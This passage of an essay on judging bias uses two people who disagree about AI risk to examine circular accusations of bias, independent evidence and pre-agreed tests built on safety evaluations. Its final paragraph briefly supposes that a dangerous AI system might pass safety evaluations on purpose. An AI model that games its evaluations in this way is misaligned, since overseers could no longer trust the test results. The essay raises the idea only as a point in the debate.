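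She could instead look at Joel's record, but this can make her reasoning circular. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias* discusses the philosopher Thomas Kelly's 2022 book of the same name, which separates bias as a criticism from the harmless sense in which a coin can be biased. According to Kelly, a person who is biased in the critical sense departs systematically from some standard of correctness. To say that someone departs from the correct answers, we need a view about which answers are correct. Kelly therefore argues that our judgements about who is biased on a topic depend on what we already believe about it.

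Suppose Clara and Joel each review the same 20 incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Joel calls 18 of them signs of serious danger, and Clara calls only two that. By her standards he has exaggerated 16 times, and by his she has missed 16 dangers. Each person's apparent errors all go in the same direction, so each looks biased to the other. Both have calculated correctly from their own view of the incidents. If Clara gives Joel's bias as a further reason to trust her view, she is counting that view twice, because she relied on it to conclude that he was biased.

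The circle isn't always a problem. We know from independent evidence that passive smoking is harmful, so we can reasonably conclude that something was wrong with reviewers who kept denying it. Kelly holds that people's views about a topic can constrain their judgements of bias rationally as well as psychologically. In *Bias Defended*, a set of replies to critics, he also maintains against the philosopher Jonathan Matheson that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to keep a belief when others disagree.

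Kelly may be right about this, but it gives Clara little practical help. If she is unbiased and Joel isn't, she may be entitled to keep her view. But Joel can say the same about himself, and a listener can't tell from their claims alone which of them is right. *Debunking the Climate Sceptic and the Threat of Self‐Defeat* (2026) considers the risk that people who dismiss climate sceptics as biased undermine their own beliefs, which political values may also have shaped.

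### Evidence that doesn't depend on the dispute

Clara and Joel can avoid this circular reasoning by looking for bias in ways that don't require them to know how dangerous AI is. In the experiment with pairs of students, for example, the experimenter handed out scores at random, so the scores contained no information about whether the test was valid. Students with good scores still trusted the test more, and someone with no opinion about the test could accept this as evidence of bias.

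Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI experts by describing a safety test to several hundred optimists and pessimists, telling half of each group that the model passed and the other half that it failed, and asking everyone how good the method was. If optimists rated the method higher when the model passed, and pessimists rated it higher when the model failed, the result would be influencing both groups' judgement of the method. This wouldn't quite prove bias, because someone with strong evidence that a model is safe can reasonably doubt a test that it fails. Asking the experts to rate the method before they learn the result would keep the result from influencing their ratings and stop them from adjusting their standards afterwards.

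Another approach is to look for conditions that make bias likely whatever the truth is. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi argues for scepticism about a class of beliefs that he identifies partly by two features: the believer loses almost nothing by being wrong, and other people scrutinise what the believer says. Many opinions about AI risk have both features. A programmer who posts that everyone will die, or that the whole idea is ridiculous, loses nothing if he is mistaken, but his friends may think less of him if he changes sides. An investor who would lose a fortune if her forecast failed has more reason to be accurate, at least about what affects her investment. People in either camp can meet these conditions, so a critic has to check them for each person.

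### A test fixed in advance

Even independent evidence can mislead if a critic looks for it only on one side. Clara could find a dozen signs of bias in Joel's history and never examine her own. Warning her about this may not be enough. In one experiment in *I AM Being Fair*, participants failed to correct for the way liking someone can bias a judgement, even after reading an explanation of this bias and being asked to correct for it.

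A safer method is for them to agree on a test before either knows the outcome. For example, they could choose 40 safety evaluations due in the coming year, agree on what would count as a worrying result, and have someone who doesn't know their predictions judge the results. Suppose Joel predicts 24 worrying results, Clara predicts 8, and there are 14. If the evaluations are independent, both errors are larger than chance would easily explain.

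Neither could then dismiss the other as the biased one, though Joel's error was larger. The test wouldn't show why they made these errors, which could come from his upbringing, her shares or an honest misunderstanding of how the systems work. People who rely on their forecasts could still correct for a consistent error without knowing its cause. The correction would be most reliable for similar evaluations in the following year and much less reliable for a forecast about superintelligence, where Joel's reasoning might be better or worse than it was about the forty tests.

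Clara and Joel might also fail to agree on a test. She might say that the forty evaluations are too artificial to show anything about real use, and he might say that a dangerous system would pass them on purpose. An accusation of bias can't settle these first-order disagreements about AI.
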